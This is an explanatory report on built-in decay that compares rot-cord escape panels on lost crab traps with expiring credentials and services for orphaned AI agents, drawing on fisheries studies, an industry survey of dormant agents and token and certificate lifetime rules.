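# Built-in decay for abandoned AI agents: what crab-trap escape panels show about credentials and services that expire

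## Lost crab traps, orphaned AI agents and the idea of built-in decay

Built-in decay is a design that makes a thing stop working unless someone maintains it. Crab fishing provides an example. A crab trap, or pot, is a cage that can sit on the seabed for years, and a lost one may go on catching animals that nobody will collect. Many fisheries therefore require crabbers to hold part of each trap shut with escape cord (or rot cord), a natural-fibre cord that rots in seawater. The trap keeps working as long as the crabber hauls it and replaces the cord; otherwise the cord gives way and the trap opens.

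Software now poses a similar problem. An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans and takes actions through tools, in a loop, with limited supervision. The people who build agents change jobs or lose interest, and the agents often keep their credentials, the keys, tokens or certificates that prove to a service that a program may use it. Engineers can set an end date for these credentials and for hosted services, which are programs, websites and file stores that run on a provider's computers for a customer. Both would then lapse unless someone renewed them. How much harm this would prevent depends partly on how closely an abandoned agent resembles an abandoned trap, and they are more alike in some ways than in others.

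### A trap with a cut line

A crabber in Puget Sound, Washington, lowers a baited pot to the bottom on a line tied to a surface buoy. The buoy marks the spot, and the line is the only way to lift the pot. A passing tug's propeller cuts the line, and the buoy drifts away. The pot stays on the bottom, undamaged and still baited. It is now a derelict trap, which is a trap that someone has lost or abandoned in the water.

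Drinkwin (2016), in *Puget Sound Lost Crab Pot Prevention Plan*, reports that towboats in some parts of the Sound tangle with crab lines up to twice a week during the season. Vessels accounted for 26% of the 947 lost pots for which removal crews could establish or infer a cause. Crabbers' mistakes, such as loose knots and lines too short for the depth, accounted for 56%, and sabotage for 10%. Most of these owners never decided to abandon their pots, so a rule that relied on them to decide to shut the pots down would have done little good.

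Escape cord works without that decision. *Escape Cord Degradation Rates in Port Townsend, WA* (Redekopp, Fisher and colleagues, 2006) describes the usual arrangements in Washington. Recreational crabbers use four strands of cord to tie an escape ring over a gap in the mesh, or three loops to close an escape panel (an opening in the side of the trap). Commercial crabbers use the cord to join a rubber strap to the hook that holds the lid down. In each arrangement, the cord is supposed to rot and leave a hole big enough for a crab.

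Without such a hole, the trap keeps catching and killing animals with nobody tending it, which is known as ghost fishing. A crabber quoted in Hakai Magazine says, "Everything that goes in dies." The original bait soon goes, but the dead animals can replace it. A trapped crab starves, or other crabs in the pot attack it, and its remains attract scavengers that enter, cannot leave and die too. Biologists call this self-baiting.

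Bullimore, Newman and colleagues (2001), in *A study of catches in a fleet of "ghost-fishing" pots*, followed the process for over a year. In August 1995 they set 12 pots, baited with thornback ray, off the Welsh island of Skomer, and divers went down on 13 days over the next 398 to tag and count the catch. By day 27 only one pot held any scrap of bait, yet the pots were still catching animals in the second year. For the first 125 days, the number of new spider crabs per pot per day roughly followed the formula

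0.0216 + 0.377/*t*,

where *t* is the number of days since the pots went in. The term with *t* in it falls from 0.377 on day 1 to about 0.013 on day 30. Some of that fall reflects the loss of the bait and some the season, since spider crabs move offshore in autumn. The constant term does not fall at all. It amounts to one new crab in each pot about every 46 days, with no bait and no fisher.

Bullimore and colleagues presume that dead animals lured the later arrivals, but they had no cleaned-out pots for comparison. Experiments that did make a comparison had mixed results. In Virginia's York River, traps with bait that imitated trapped fish caught about 0.79 blue crabs a day, against 0.39 for empty traps. Cerbule's *Comparing fishing catch efficiency of self-baited, ghost snow crab pots* describes a Barents Sea trial that put one dead snow crab in each test pot and squid in the ordinary ones.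 The pots with dead crabs caught only 0.4% as many crabs of marketable size as the pots with squid. *Pot losses and associated implications in Barents sea snow crab fishery* reports a higher figure for empty pots in the same fishery, which initially catch 8.3% of what commercial pots take, with a confidence interval of 4.3% to 13.7%.

The snow crab trial used few pots in a single season, but the gap is so wide that chance is an unlikely explanation. Cerbule suggests that the smell of dead crabs may repel other crabs. The Virginia traps imitated dead fish, so the results may differ because dead fish attract crabs to a lost trap better than dead crabs do. Ghost fishing does not depend on self-baiting, because crabs also wander into empty pots or use them for shelter, and an intact pot traps them too.

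### An agent whose builder has left

In an invented software case, an analyst at a wholesale firm builds an agent that opens the week's supplier invoices every Monday, compares them with the orders database and emails suppliers about any mismatches. When the analyst leaves for another job, the firm closes their email account and collects their laptop, but nobody touches the agent. It logs in with its own key, runs on a rented computer and charges its costs to a departmental card, so it keeps running every Monday. A few months later, the firm moves its orders to a new system and leaves the old database in place. The agent keeps comparing new invoices with old orders, finds no matches and sends every supplier a complaint.

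That is an orphaned agent, one that can still act but that no person or organisation is looking after. The firm may well own it legally, but nobody reads its output, knows what it is for, or would notice if it went wrong.

To see where decay could enter, it helps to know what such an agent consists of. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, describe a model with two layers of software around it. The harness runs the loop: it turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools and services. The model plans a step, the harness carries it out, the outcome returns to the model, and the cycle repeats. (By "plans" Reid and colleagues mean only that the model produces output that would count as planning if a person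 had produced it.)

To do anything on a given Monday, that assembly needs a model, which many firms reach over the network and pay for by use. It also needs a computer to run the harness, and credentials for the invoice folder, the database, the mail system and usually the model itself. Someone has to pay the bills, and something has to trigger the work, such as a timer, an incoming message or a request from another program.

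A trap on the seabed has no running costs and no supplier, so fisheries had to add a part that rots. An agent depends on several supplies, each of which somebody could set to run out, so in principle an agent has more places to build in decay than a trap does. But firms usually arrange for these supplies to continue by default. The card is charged each month and the timer fires each week, even if nobody remembers why.

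### Orphaned is not the same as dormant

A dormant agent is one that has not run for some time, whether or not it has an owner. An agent can also be forgotten without being dormant, like the invoice agent, which still runs every week. People easily confuse the two because a forgotten program sounds like one that does nothing. An agent can be tended or untended, and either active or dormant, which gives four cases.

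| | Busy | Idle |
|---|---|---|
| **Tended** | The invoice agent while the analyst still checks its emails; a baited trap that its owner hauls every day | A quarterly reporting agent between reports; traps stacked on the dock |
| **Untended** | The invoice agent after the analyst has left; a derelict trap that is still catching | An agent left over from a trial, with a key that still works; a derelict trap that is empty but intact |

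The quarterly reporting agent shows what goes wrong when people treat idleness as a sign of abandonment. A finance team uses it four times a year, and an accountant checks the result. The agent then does nothing for about three months. If someone deleted it in the tenth week because it was inactive, its owners would find it missing when the next report was due.

An untended agent does no harm while it is idle, but if its credentials still work, a trigger is enough to start it again. The Skomer pots were in much the same condition. They stayed intact throughout, and their catch rate fell to its lowest somewhere between day 125 and day 270, then rose again, possibly because the water had warmed.

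### The Arrakis numbers

In October 2026, Arrakis Security published figures on how many agents sit idle in this way. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports that the company examined thousands of agents in its customers' live production systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the agents that were still enabled had no recorded run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had none in the previous 180.

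The 180-day measure is more informative than the 60-day one because some of the agents ran on weekly, monthly or quarterly schedules. A working quarterly agent goes about 91 days between runs, so it would count as inactive on the 60-day measure for the last month of every quarter, but never on the 180-day measure. Ordinary schedules could therefore account for some of the 32% of agents that last ran between 60 and 180 days earlier, but for few of the 44% that had not run in 180 days, unless many of those run once a year or only on request. However, the 180-day figure depends on complete run records from well before the 12-week study.

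About a quarter of the idle agents would start in response to an unsigned webhook from outside the company. A webhook is a web address that starts a program when a message arrives there, and "unsigned" means that the agent cannot check who sent the message. In some cases, anyone who knew the address could run the agent. Across all agents, including busy ones, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, so dormant agents do not look much more exposed than the rest, though they may have fewer people watching them. Arrakis also found that 19% of agents used keys and tokens that never expired and were stored directly in the agent's configuration, and that 70% were connected to at least one service it classed as sensitive, such as cloud storage.

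These figures come from one vendor's customers, who may run more agents than most firms or manage them more carefully, so it is hard to tell which way the sample biases the result. A security company also has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. Hackread published the press release as *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026), a headline that readers could mistake for a finding about AI agents in general.

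A larger problem is that the study measured only inactivity. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says that when an agent falls out of use "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". That may be right, but a record of last runs does not show whether anyone is responsible for an agent. The percentages do not measure damage either. The wholesale firm's invoice agent is the one that most resembles a ghost-fishing trap, but it ran last Monday, so a survey of this kind would count it as active. The 76% therefore includes some agents that have owners and leaves out some orphans, so it is not a rate of abandonment.

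### What counts as built-in decay

Most of the ways security teams can stop a program depend on a person. A kill switch lets someone halt a system at once, and revocation lets someone cancel a credential before it expires. Both can take effect within minutes, much sooner than controls that wait for a set date, so they are better tools for an agent that somebody is watching. They do little about a forgotten agent, because somebody has to know it exists and decide to stop it.

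Expiry needs no such decision, because a credential or service stops being valid on a date set in advance, without anyone acting. A person or a program can postpone that date by renewing the credential or service, so whether expiry stops an orphaned agent depends on what renewal requires. Many organisations replace keys on a schedule so that a stolen copy soon stops working. This is sensible protection against theft, but if a program replaces the key and passes the new one to the agent, an orphaned agent will keep its access for as long as that program runs, even though every key expires on time.

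For abandoned things, a design has built-in decay if it meets four conditions. This test is original to this report and does not come from fisheries law or any security standard.

1. Decay starts without anyone acting.
2. Only real maintenance puts it off.
3. It removes the power to harm.
4. It leaves nothing a stranger can take over.

Escape cord starts to decay by itself if it is made of natural fibre, because bacteria in the water break it down. A monthly email asking owners to switch off agents they no longer use is not built-in decay, because it relies on the owner to act. The reminder about the invoice agent, for example, would go to the analyst's closed account.

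Real maintenance means that somebody has looked at the trap or agent and still wants it. Crab fishing almost guarantees this, because a crabber can't tie new cord on a trap without hauling it up, and so can't renew a lost one. In software, a script can renew the key of an agent that no one has looked at for years, and so can a hurried administrator who approves four hundred renewals at once. Real maintenance is probably the hardest of the conditions for a software designer to meet.

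Built-in decay can also finish without removing the danger. Dungeness crab pots in Alaska have their release mechanism on the top, where it is useless if the pot lands upside down. Long, Cummiskey and Munk (2014), in *Effects of ghost fishing on the population of red king crab*, report that eight of the 70 derelict Dungeness pots divers found in one Alaskan bay were upside down. An agent with several credentials can fail similarly. If the invoice agent's key to the orders database expired but its key to the mail system did not, it might keep emailing suppliers with no orders to check against.

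The condition about strangers matters little for crab traps, because anyone who finds a trap with an open panel must haul it up and mend it before it will hold a crab again. Lapsed software can leave behind something that a stranger can use much more easily. For example, the invoice agent might send a copy of each week's results to a web address that the firm rents by the year. If the firm lets the address lapse, someone else may register it and receive the results.

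## How well escape panels stop lost traps from killing crabs

An escape panel saves a crab only if the crabber used a cord that can rot, the cord gives way fairly soon, the opened panel leaves a hole the crab can get through, and the crab finds that hole while it is still fit to leave. Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time. The cords rot fairly dependably, and the more serious failures come from missing or unsuitable cords and from doors that crabs can't open.

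### From rotting cord to open trap

On a commercial pot in Washington, the cord links the lid's rubber strap to its hook. The crabber undoes the hook on every haul, so a fraying cord is easy to spot and replace. On a lost pot, the cord rots until the pull of the strap snaps it, which releases the hook and loosens the lid. A crab still has to reach the top of the pot and push the lid open to get out.

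Cord on a side opening helps crabs more, because when the cord rots, the ring or panel drops off and leaves a clear gap in the mesh. The early tests in Washington studied only the cord, and nobody published figures for the region on how well crabs escape from different traps until 2023.

### The rules in Washington, Alaska and Norway

Washington's current rule for commercial pots, in the Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife's *WSR 26-11-003* (2026), took effect on 7 June 2026. Crabbers can either fasten the lid hooks or tie-down straps with degradable cord, so that the lid opens freely once the cord has gone, or use the cord to close an opening of at least 3 by 5 inches in the mesh. The opening must be in the top half of the pot and clear of entry tunnels and bait boxes. In both cases, the cord must be a single strand of untreated cotton, hemp, jute, sisal or other natural fibre, no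 thicker than thread size 120 (about an eighth of an inch). Crabbers may not double the strand or wrap it several times when they lace the mesh shut.

Much of the new text restates the old rule in a tidier order. But it also allows natural fibres other than the four it names, and bans any modification, treatment or preparation meant to make the cord last longer. The old text already required untreated twine, but the ban covers every method of preserving it. This matters for built-in decay because a crabber who preserved the cord would delay that decay without ever hauling the pot.

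The department proposed the changes in February in *WSR 26-04-129* (2026), saying they would make the rule clearer and easier to enforce without requiring crabbers to buy new gear. It left the thickness limit at 120, although thinner cotton rots sooner.

The Washington State Legislature's *General gear requirements* gives recreational crabbers a third option, which is to secure the lid, or a side that serves as the lid, with up to three single loops of cord. Recreational crabbers who break the rule commit an infraction, while a commercial crabber who fishes without a lawful escape mechanism commits a gross misdemeanor.

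Washington also requires at least two permanent escape rings in every commercial crab pot, each at least 4¼ inches across on the inside. Unlike a ring tied on with cord, these are always open so that undersized crabs can leave while the pot is fishing, but they don't help a full-grown male escape from a lost pot.

Alaska allows only thinner cord. The Alaska Administrative Code's *Escape mechanism for shellfish and groundfish pots* requires most pots to have a slit at least 18 inches long in a side wall, closed by a single length of untreated cotton no thicker than 30-thread. Dungeness crabbers may instead tie down the lid strap with one loop of cotton no thicker than 60-thread. For king crab, Tanner crab and several other fisheries, but not Dungeness, the state also accepts a galvanic timed release, a metal link that corrodes in seawater and must release within 30 days. The Alaska Department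 of Fish and Game's *Shellfish Regulations* (2026), a summary for sport and personal use in the southwest of the state, repeats the same cord limits.

In Norway, the Fiskeridirektoratet (Directorate of Fisheries) requires escape holes in crab pots. Its fitting instructions for commercial crews, *Monteringsbeskrivelse for hummer- og krabbeteiner*, call for untreated cotton cord up to 4 mm thick with no core of another material. A single break in the cord must free the hole, because a cord wound around every bar of the mesh has to rot through in several places before a gap appears. Alaska deals with the same problem by allowing knots only at the ends of the twine and forbidding crabbers to loop it around the bars.

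| | Thickest cord | Opening | Position of a mesh opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington, commercial pots** | 120-thread natural fibre, about 3 mm | The lid, or 3 by 5 inches | Top half of the pot |
| **Alaska, Dungeness pots** | 60-thread cotton on a lid strap, 30-thread on a side opening | The lid, or a slit 18 inches long (10 by 6 inches in rigid mesh) | Within 6 inches of the bottom |
| **Norway, commercial crab and lobster pots** | 4 mm cotton | Wide enough for a 15 cm cylinder | Anywhere except the bottom |

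Washington and Alaska put the side opening at opposite ends of the pot, and neither state explains why in its rule. The regulators agree, however, that the opening has to be where the animals end up. In pots with more than one chamber, Norway requires the hole to be in the inner holding chamber, and Washington has a similar requirement for spot shrimp pots.

### How long the cord lasts

Redekopp and colleagues hung eight kinds of cord from a pier in Port Townsend on 22 May 2006 and checked them about once a week until 22 September. They tested three copies of each cord on an escape ring, three on a panel, and three between a strap and a hook, for a total of 72 samples. At every check they tugged each loop with a force of about 1.5 pounds. They counted a cord as rotten when the loop broke and no longer held the metal in place.

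| Cord | Days to failure (nine samples) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Hemp, 48-pound | 30–64 | 43 |
| Hemp, 20-pound | 37–57 | 49 |
| Sisal | 44–57 | 54 |
| Jute | 64–78 | 66 |
| Cotton, 40-count | 57–71 | 67 |
| Cotton, 80-count | 78–106 | 97 |
| Cotton, 120-count | 92–117 | 105 |
| Cotton-polyester blend | None failed in four months | – |

All 63 natural-fibre samples gave way, and none of the nine cotton-polyester samples did. The thicker 120-count cotton cord lasted more than five weeks longer than the thinner 40-count cotton. The thicker hemp cord gave way slightly sooner than the thinner hemp, which may be chance. The vast majority of the escape cord in the Puget Sound fishery at the time was 120-count cotton, the slowest natural cord in the test to give way.

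Redekopp and colleagues concluded that cord under tension on a hook generally lasts a week or two longer than cord on a ring or panel, possibly because tension packs the fibres together and leaves less room for bacteria. Their individual results only partly support this. Hemp, sisal and jute lasted longest on the hooks, averaging 59 days, against 53 on the rings and 47 on the panels. But cotton, the cord commercial crabbers use, averaged 87 days on the hooks and 94 on the rings, so the commercial hook arrangement does not seem to make it last longer.

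The test took place at one pier in one summer, in water between 10.3 and 12.2 °C. Crab pots in the region sit in water from about 8 to 17 °C, some of it with much less oxygen. The cords also hung undisturbed between checks, whereas a crabber stretches and releases the strap on every haul, which could snap a cord before it has fully rotted.

Results from other waters vary widely. Redekopp and colleagues cite a trial in Barbados in which hemp failed in 22 to 26 days, and Alaskan tests in Cook Inlet in which 30-thread cotton lasted 50 to 106 days and 60-thread lasted 57 to 139. The slowest 30-thread cords in Cook Inlet outlasted the fastest 60-thread cords by about seven weeks. Alaskan managers suspect that cord lasts longer in cold water, and others suspect that low oxygen also slows decay, but the Port Townsend test varied neither. Limiting a cord's thickness can make it likely to fail within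 a few months but can't fix the date, so cord is a much less precise timer than a credential's expiry date.

The Norwegian evidence is closer to what happens in practice because it comes from traps that people really lost. *Spøkelsesfiske og teinetap i Sør-Norge* (Thorbjørnsen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025), a report on ghost fishing in southern Norway, covers 133 recovered traps with a known date of loss. The cord had rotted in 65 and was intact in 68. A statistical model fitted to these cases estimated a 50% chance that a cord had rotted after 130 days. An earlier version with only 21 traps gave 147 days.

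Two choices the researchers had to make probably push the 130-day figure down. They counted from the day of loss, although the cord had often been in the water before that, so a new cord would last longer than 130 days. They also left out traps that had been missing for more than a year, reasoning that a cord still intact after so long was probably not legal cord. Even without those traps, half the cords were still holding after more than four months. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring how long legal cotton lasts, but it makes the figure too optimistic as an estimate of how long real traps stay shut, because it removes some of the worst failures.

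### Twenty-four traps followed for a year

Researchers in Washington set 24 traps, half recreational and half commercial, at two sites to simulate lost traps and find out what happens to the crabs. Divers visited weekly until the bait was gone, then every two weeks for the rest of a year, and tagged every Dungeness crab they found inside. The traps caught 1,077 crabs, of which 500 died and 421 escaped. The other 156 were either still alive in the traps at the end or unaccounted for.

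Deaths started slowly, then settled at 0.058 crabs per trap per day, or about one every 17 days. The totals give a similar rate, since 500 deaths in 24 traps over 365 days comes to 0.057. The researchers estimated that a lost trap with escape cord keeps fishing for 126 days, and one without cord for 2.2 years, until another part fails.

They then scaled this up to the Salish Sea, the inland waters that include Puget Sound. Crabbers on the Washington side lose an estimated 12,193 traps a year. The researchers estimated the resulting deaths at 178,874 "legal male equivalents", equal to 4.5% of the value of recent harvests. This unit converts females and undersized males into the number of legal-sized males they are worth to the fishery. To reduce the deaths, the researchers proposed thinner cord and trap design changes.

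The large gap between 126 days and 2.2 years is the main evidence that escape cord saves crabs, but it is partly an estimate, because a one-year experiment can't follow a trap for 2.2 years. It is also based on the assumption that a trap stops killing once its cord has rotted, which is not true of every design.

### Traps with no proper cord

Escape cord can't help if the crabber never fitted it. Crews who recovered derelict traps from Port Gardner in 2005 found no escape cord on 26% of the commercial traps and 15% of the recreational ones. In Port Susan the following year, the figures were 43% and 24%. Redekopp and colleagues, who report both surveys, thought improving compliance should come before changing the cord.

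They suspected that some offenders had made an honest mistake. Synthetic cord can look like cotton, and a crabber who buys it may believe the pot is legal. The usual check in the field is to hold a flame to a dry end, since natural fibre burns and synthetic fibre melts. The mistake matters because even partly synthetic cord can keep a panel shut, as the cotton-polyester samples at Port Townsend did for the whole test.

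Commercial crabbers did worse in both surveys, which is surprising because they know the rules and handle pots for a living. One possible reason is that they are tempted to use stronger cord, since a crabber can lose up to 40 legal crabs when the cord snaps on a working pot. A recovered trap wouldn't show whether the crabber broke the rules by mistake or on purpose.

The surveys may also have counted some traps as lacking cord when the cord had simply rotted away, since someone who pulls up a trap years later has to work out whether it ever had any. In Norway, Thorbjørnsen and colleagues judged this from the state of the trap. They assumed that cord had once held the hook if a lid hung open with its hook missing or undone, and that cord had once laced shut any hole in the side, even though divers sometimes cut holes in traps they can't bring up. If the Washington crews made no such allowance,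 the true share of traps without cord was lower than they reported.

In Norway, fisheries inspectors found escape cord on 88% of the working traps they checked in 2024, but only 25% of the derelict traps that crews recovered that year had cord or showed signs of having had it. The main reason is that many of the derelict traps went into the sea before cord was required for their type. Norway first required it in lobster traps in 2018 and added the other fisheries one by one, finishing with snow crab in 2024.

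The share of derelict traps with cord is changing slowly. It was 19% in 2020, fell to 14% in 2022 and then rose to 25%, even though recreational lobster fishers alone lost an estimated 8,330 traps in 2024, most of them presumably with cord. A rule about new gear doesn't change gear that is already lost, so old traps can outnumber new ones for years. Most of the old traps, however, have stopped working for other reasons. Of the derelict traps without cord that crews recovered in 2024, only 26% could still catch anything, and 12% had animals in them.

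The 88% is probably too high, because Thorbjørnsen and colleagues counted some traps as having cord when the cord could not have worked. Inspectors sometimes found the hook fastened to something other than the cord, or a plastic cable tie holding the door shut alongside the cotton. Such traps would pass a quick inspection even though their doors would stay shut after the cotton rotted.

### Openings that crabs cannot use

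A lid can also keep crabs in even when it is free to open. For *Determining effectiveness of dungeness crab escapement in derelict traps* (2023), Antonelis, Drinkwin and colleagues put crabs in 13 designs of recreational trap, some of them modified, and set up each trap as if its cord had already rotted. The worst designs had a door in the top, set in from the edge, that the crab had to push open. It helped to add a bungee cord that pulled the door open once the escape cord had rotted, but some crabs still did not get out. The best designs had a clear opening in a side wall or along the top edge.

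A crabber can therefore obey the law and still lose a trap that goes on killing crabs. Washington accepts a lid that opens freely when the cord breaks, whether or not a crab can use it. A person may well be able to open a top door easily, but a crab has to find it from below, away from the walls, and then lift it.

The problem seems large. *Crab Pot Escapement Study Underway in Washington*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) Marine Debris Program, describes tests of five pot designs in 2014 and 2015. It states that up to 30,000 crabs a year die in Puget Sound pots whose design hinders escape even after the cord has gone. The programme doesn't explain how it reached this figure, which is an upper limit. If it is roughly right, poor doors cause a substantial share of all crab deaths in the region's lost traps.

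As a simple fix, Antonelis and colleagues suggest that crabbers detach one of the permanent escape rings and tie it back on with escape cord. When the cord rots, the ring falls off and leaves a hole big enough for a full-grown crab to walk through. Crabbers can make this change to their existing traps with a few more inches of cotton cord. Antonelis and colleagues report that their results are already influencing fishery managers and trap manufacturers.

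The best position for an escape hole depends on the animal. When the Fiskeridirektoratet considered escape holes for fish traps, it reported tests in which a hole in the roof worked well for fish but not for lobsters. In the tests, it made little difference whether a side hole was on a long or a short wall. Fish and crustaceans also kept entering the open traps without bait, though in smaller numbers. An escape hole therefore makes a lost trap harmless by letting animals leave, not by keeping them out.

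An opening is also useless if the trap lands on it, as happened with the upside-down Dungeness pots in Alaska. The state requires collapsible groundfish pots, which fishers call slinky pots, to have two openings on opposite sides, so that one is likely to be clear however the pot lands. Dungeness pots need only one opening, and a lid strap satisfies the rule.

Making the whole panel biodegradable avoids the problem of heavy doors. In 2012 Bilkovic and colleagues described a biodegradable plastic panel, with a built-in escape ring, that they had tested on blue crab pots in Chesapeake Bay. It broke down after about a year, and working pots fitted with it caught as many crabs as ordinary ones. But a year is a long time for a lost pot to stay closed, more than three times as long as the thickest cotton lasted at Port Townsend.

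### Crabs that get out too late

Even an escape panel that works may open too late for the crabs already inside. People in the commercial crab trade told a consultant that a healthy crab in a net pen becomes lethargic and vulnerable to other animals after about three weeks, and can't be sold after four. Conditions in a lost pot are probably worse, because the crabs are crowded and have nothing to eat except each other. This evidence is thin because it comes from traders' experience, not an experiment, but it fits with how slowly deaths began in the 24 traps.

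Thick cotton cord took 13 to 17 weeks to rot at Port Townsend. A crab that entered on the first day would have been inside for about three months when the lid came loose and may well have died by then, but one that entered a week before the cord broke could probably leave in good condition. Escape cord therefore does little for the first animals in a lost trap. It mainly helps those that arrive in the last few weeks before the trap opens, and above all those that would have entered during the next two years.

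A cord that rots faster would save some of the crabs that enter soon after a trap is lost. Hemp lasted between four and nine weeks in the same test, and a galvanic release opens within 30 days, close to when crabs weaken. Thorbjørnsen and colleagues suggest thinner cotton for wrasse traps, which catch more fish and shellfish after loss than any other kind of trap in Norway. But crabbers would have to replace faster-rotting cord more often or risk losing catch from pots they are still using.

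### How much the missing cord matters

The figures from the 24 traps make it possible to compare these failures, at least roughly. At 0.058 deaths a day, a trap with cord kills

0.058 × 126 ≈ 7 crabs

before it opens, and a trap without cord kills

0.058 × 803 ≈ 47 crabs

over 2.2 years. Suppose that crabbers lose 100 traps and that 20 of them have no cord, which is within the range of the Washington surveys. The 80 traps with cord kill about 585 crabs and the 20 without kill about 931. A fifth of the traps thus cause 61% of the deaths.

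If none of the 100 traps had cord, they would kill about 4,657 crabs. With cord on 80 of them, they would kill 1,516, so even imperfect compliance prevents about two-thirds of the deaths. Adding cord to the last 20 would cut the remaining deaths by more than half, to 731.

Thinner cord helps much less when some traps have no cord at all. At Port Townsend, 40-count cotton lasted about two-thirds as long as 120-count. If switching to thinner cotton shortened the 126 days in the same proportion, to about 80, the 80 traps with cord would kill 371 crabs instead of 585. The total would fall by only 14%, because the 20 traps without cord would kill as many crabs as before. Thinner cord would save crabs, as the researchers who recommended it said, but on these numbers only about a quarter as many as full compliance would.

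The example assumes that a trap kills at a constant rate until it stops. Since deaths began slowly, it probably overstates how many crabs a trap with cord kills in its 126 days, and so understates the share of deaths in traps without cord. The rate for the second year is a guess, because nobody watched the 24 traps for that long. Bullimore and colleagues saw the catch in their Welsh pots fall and then recover over a similar period, so the real rate could be higher or lower than the constant one.

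The example also assumes that every trap with cord becomes harmless when the cord rots. If 10 of those 80 traps had top doors that no crab could lift, and kept killing for as long as traps without cord, they would add about 393 deaths and raise the total by a quarter. Thinner cord would save fewer crabs than that. A crabber who wants to kill fewer crabs should first check that the trap has real cord, then that the opening works, and only then consider the cord's thickness.

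Redekopp and colleagues gave a lower estimate of the deaths. Using data from an older experiment with simulated lost traps in the Fraser River estuary in British Columbia, they calculated that a trap with legal cotton cord kills one to three crabs before it opens, a trap with hemp cord kills less than one, and a trap with no cord kills about nine in its first year. At 0.058 deaths a day, a trap with no cord would kill 21 crabs in that year. Much of the difference is probably because the Fraser River traps had fewer crabs to catch. They caught 16 each per year, compared with about 45 for the Washington traps.

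The choice between these estimates changes the number of dead crabs by a factor of more than two, but it does not change the share that the missing cord is responsible for. If the daily rate is the same in every trap, it cancels out, and the share depends only on how long each kind of trap fishes. With *p* as the proportion of lost traps that have no cord, their share of the deaths is

803*p* / (803*p* + 126(1 − *p*)).

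Traps without cord would cause more than half of the deaths once *p* exceeds about 14%. All four Washington figures are above that, ranging from 15% to 43%. The traps' share of deaths would be 53% at the lowest figure and 83% at the highest.

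## Credentials that expire

An expiry date is a more precise timer than escape cord, but it is easier to postpone. A crabber has to haul up the trap to replace its cord, whereas a program can renew its own credential without anyone checking what it is doing.

### From issue to expiry

The wholesale firm's invoice agent needs access to the orders database. Suppose the analyst logs in and approves the agent, and the database's login server issues a credential, a secret string of characters. The agent sends this credential with each request, and the database answers only if the credential is genuine, covers the requested action and has not expired. Before it expires, a person or the agent can request a replacement. If neither does, the database refuses the agent's next request after the expiry time, even though the agent is still running.

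A permanent key never reaches those last stages and works until somebody revokes it. Arrakis found that 19% of agents used such keys or tokens.

Many services instead split the credential in two, using a standard called OAuth. OAuth lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The program sends an access token, which lasts for minutes or hours, with every request. It also holds a refresh token, which lasts for weeks and is sent only to the login server to get the next access token. The access token is sent more often, so it has more chances to leak, but anyone who obtains it can use it only briefly.

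Zendesk (2026), which sells customer-support software, now gives access tokens 30 minutes and refresh tokens 30 days unless a developer chooses otherwise. Salesforce, whose software stores firms' sales and customer records, recommends 15 minutes for access tokens and no more than 90 days for refresh tokens. But Salesforce's *Use the Default Connected App Securely* warns that its command-line program, by default, creates a connection whose access and refresh tokens never expire unless an administrator adds expiry dates in the settings.

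The other common type is the certificate, which ties a name to a cryptographic key. A web server presents its certificate whenever a browser or other program connects, and that program checks the name, the validity dates and the issuer's signature.

| Credential | Typical lifetime | What renewal takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Permanent key** | No end date | Nothing |
| **Access token** | 30 minutes by default at Zendesk, which allows 5 minutes to 48 hours | A valid refresh token |
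| **Refresh token** | 30 days by default at Zendesk, which allows 7 to 90 days | Use of the token by the program |
| **Public web certificate** | Up to 200 days in 2026 | Proof that the applicant controls the web address |

Escape-cord rules can't change traps that are already lost, but a software provider can put an end date on credentials it issued years ago. Zendesk applied its limits to new connections from outside developers and to existing ones that had gone unused for three months, a group likely to include forgotten programs. Shopify, which runs online shops, requires expiring tokens in public apps created from 1 April 2026 but exempts older ones, so an app whose developer lost interest in 2024 can keep a token with no end date.

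### Web certificates and the move to 47 days

Certificates have the firmest timetable. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted to cut their maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favour, five abstaining and none against, with support from all four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla). Helme, who writes about web security, lists the limits as 200 days for certificates issued from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029. Issuers leave themselves a small margin; DigiCert, for example, already stops at 199 days and will go down to 99 two weeks before the 2027 deadline.

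The forum's main argument is that a certificate reflects the facts on the day it is issued and becomes less accurate afterwards. A firm may sell its web address or lose control of its key while the old certificate remains valid. If such a change comes at a random point in the certificate's term, the certificate stays valid afterwards for half its full term on average, or about 199 days under the old limit and 24 under the new one.

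A 47-day limit also means about eight renewals a year, up from about one, and few firms will do that by hand. The forum expects more of them to automate renewal and counts this as a side benefit. For abandoned services the benefit is mixed, because an annual renewal gave somebody a reason to ask whether the firm still needed the server, and a script that renews every few weeks removes that reason.

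By 2029, issuers will also have to recheck control of a web address if their last check is more than ten days old. That catches a server whose owner has lost the address. But a forgotten server at an address the firm still holds can pass the check automatically.

The schedule covers only certificates that identify servers on the public internet, not an agent's own keys. It also would not protect an agent with an unsecured webhook, because the visitor checks the certificate's expiry date, and an attacker who wants to start the agent can skip that check.

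### What an end date guarantees

If a credential has a fixed end date and nobody can renew it, every copy becomes useless after that date, including copies on a lost laptop, in an old email or in a thief's files. The owner does not have to know that those copies exist.

Revoking a web certificate is less certain than letting it expire. The forum's ballot explains that browsers must check for revocation with a separate status service, which may be slow or unreachable, and that issuers sometimes revoke late even when they know exactly which certificates are bad. A browser needs only a clock to enforce the end date written into a certificate, and the ballot calls that enforcement "incredibly reliable".

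A token's expiry date is a weaker guarantee if a service checks it only at certain moments. An older edition of Salesforce's documentation describes a refresh token that expires after one hour while its user works for two. The user notices nothing at the one-hour mark and keeps access until the current session ends, because Salesforce checks the refresh token only when the program then asks for a new session.

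A refresh token's 30-day limit often runs from its last use. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* required software partners to adopt such a limit by 11 May 2026. Salesforce cancels a refresh token only after 30 days without use, so a thief with a copy can keep the access alive by using it, with no fixed end date.

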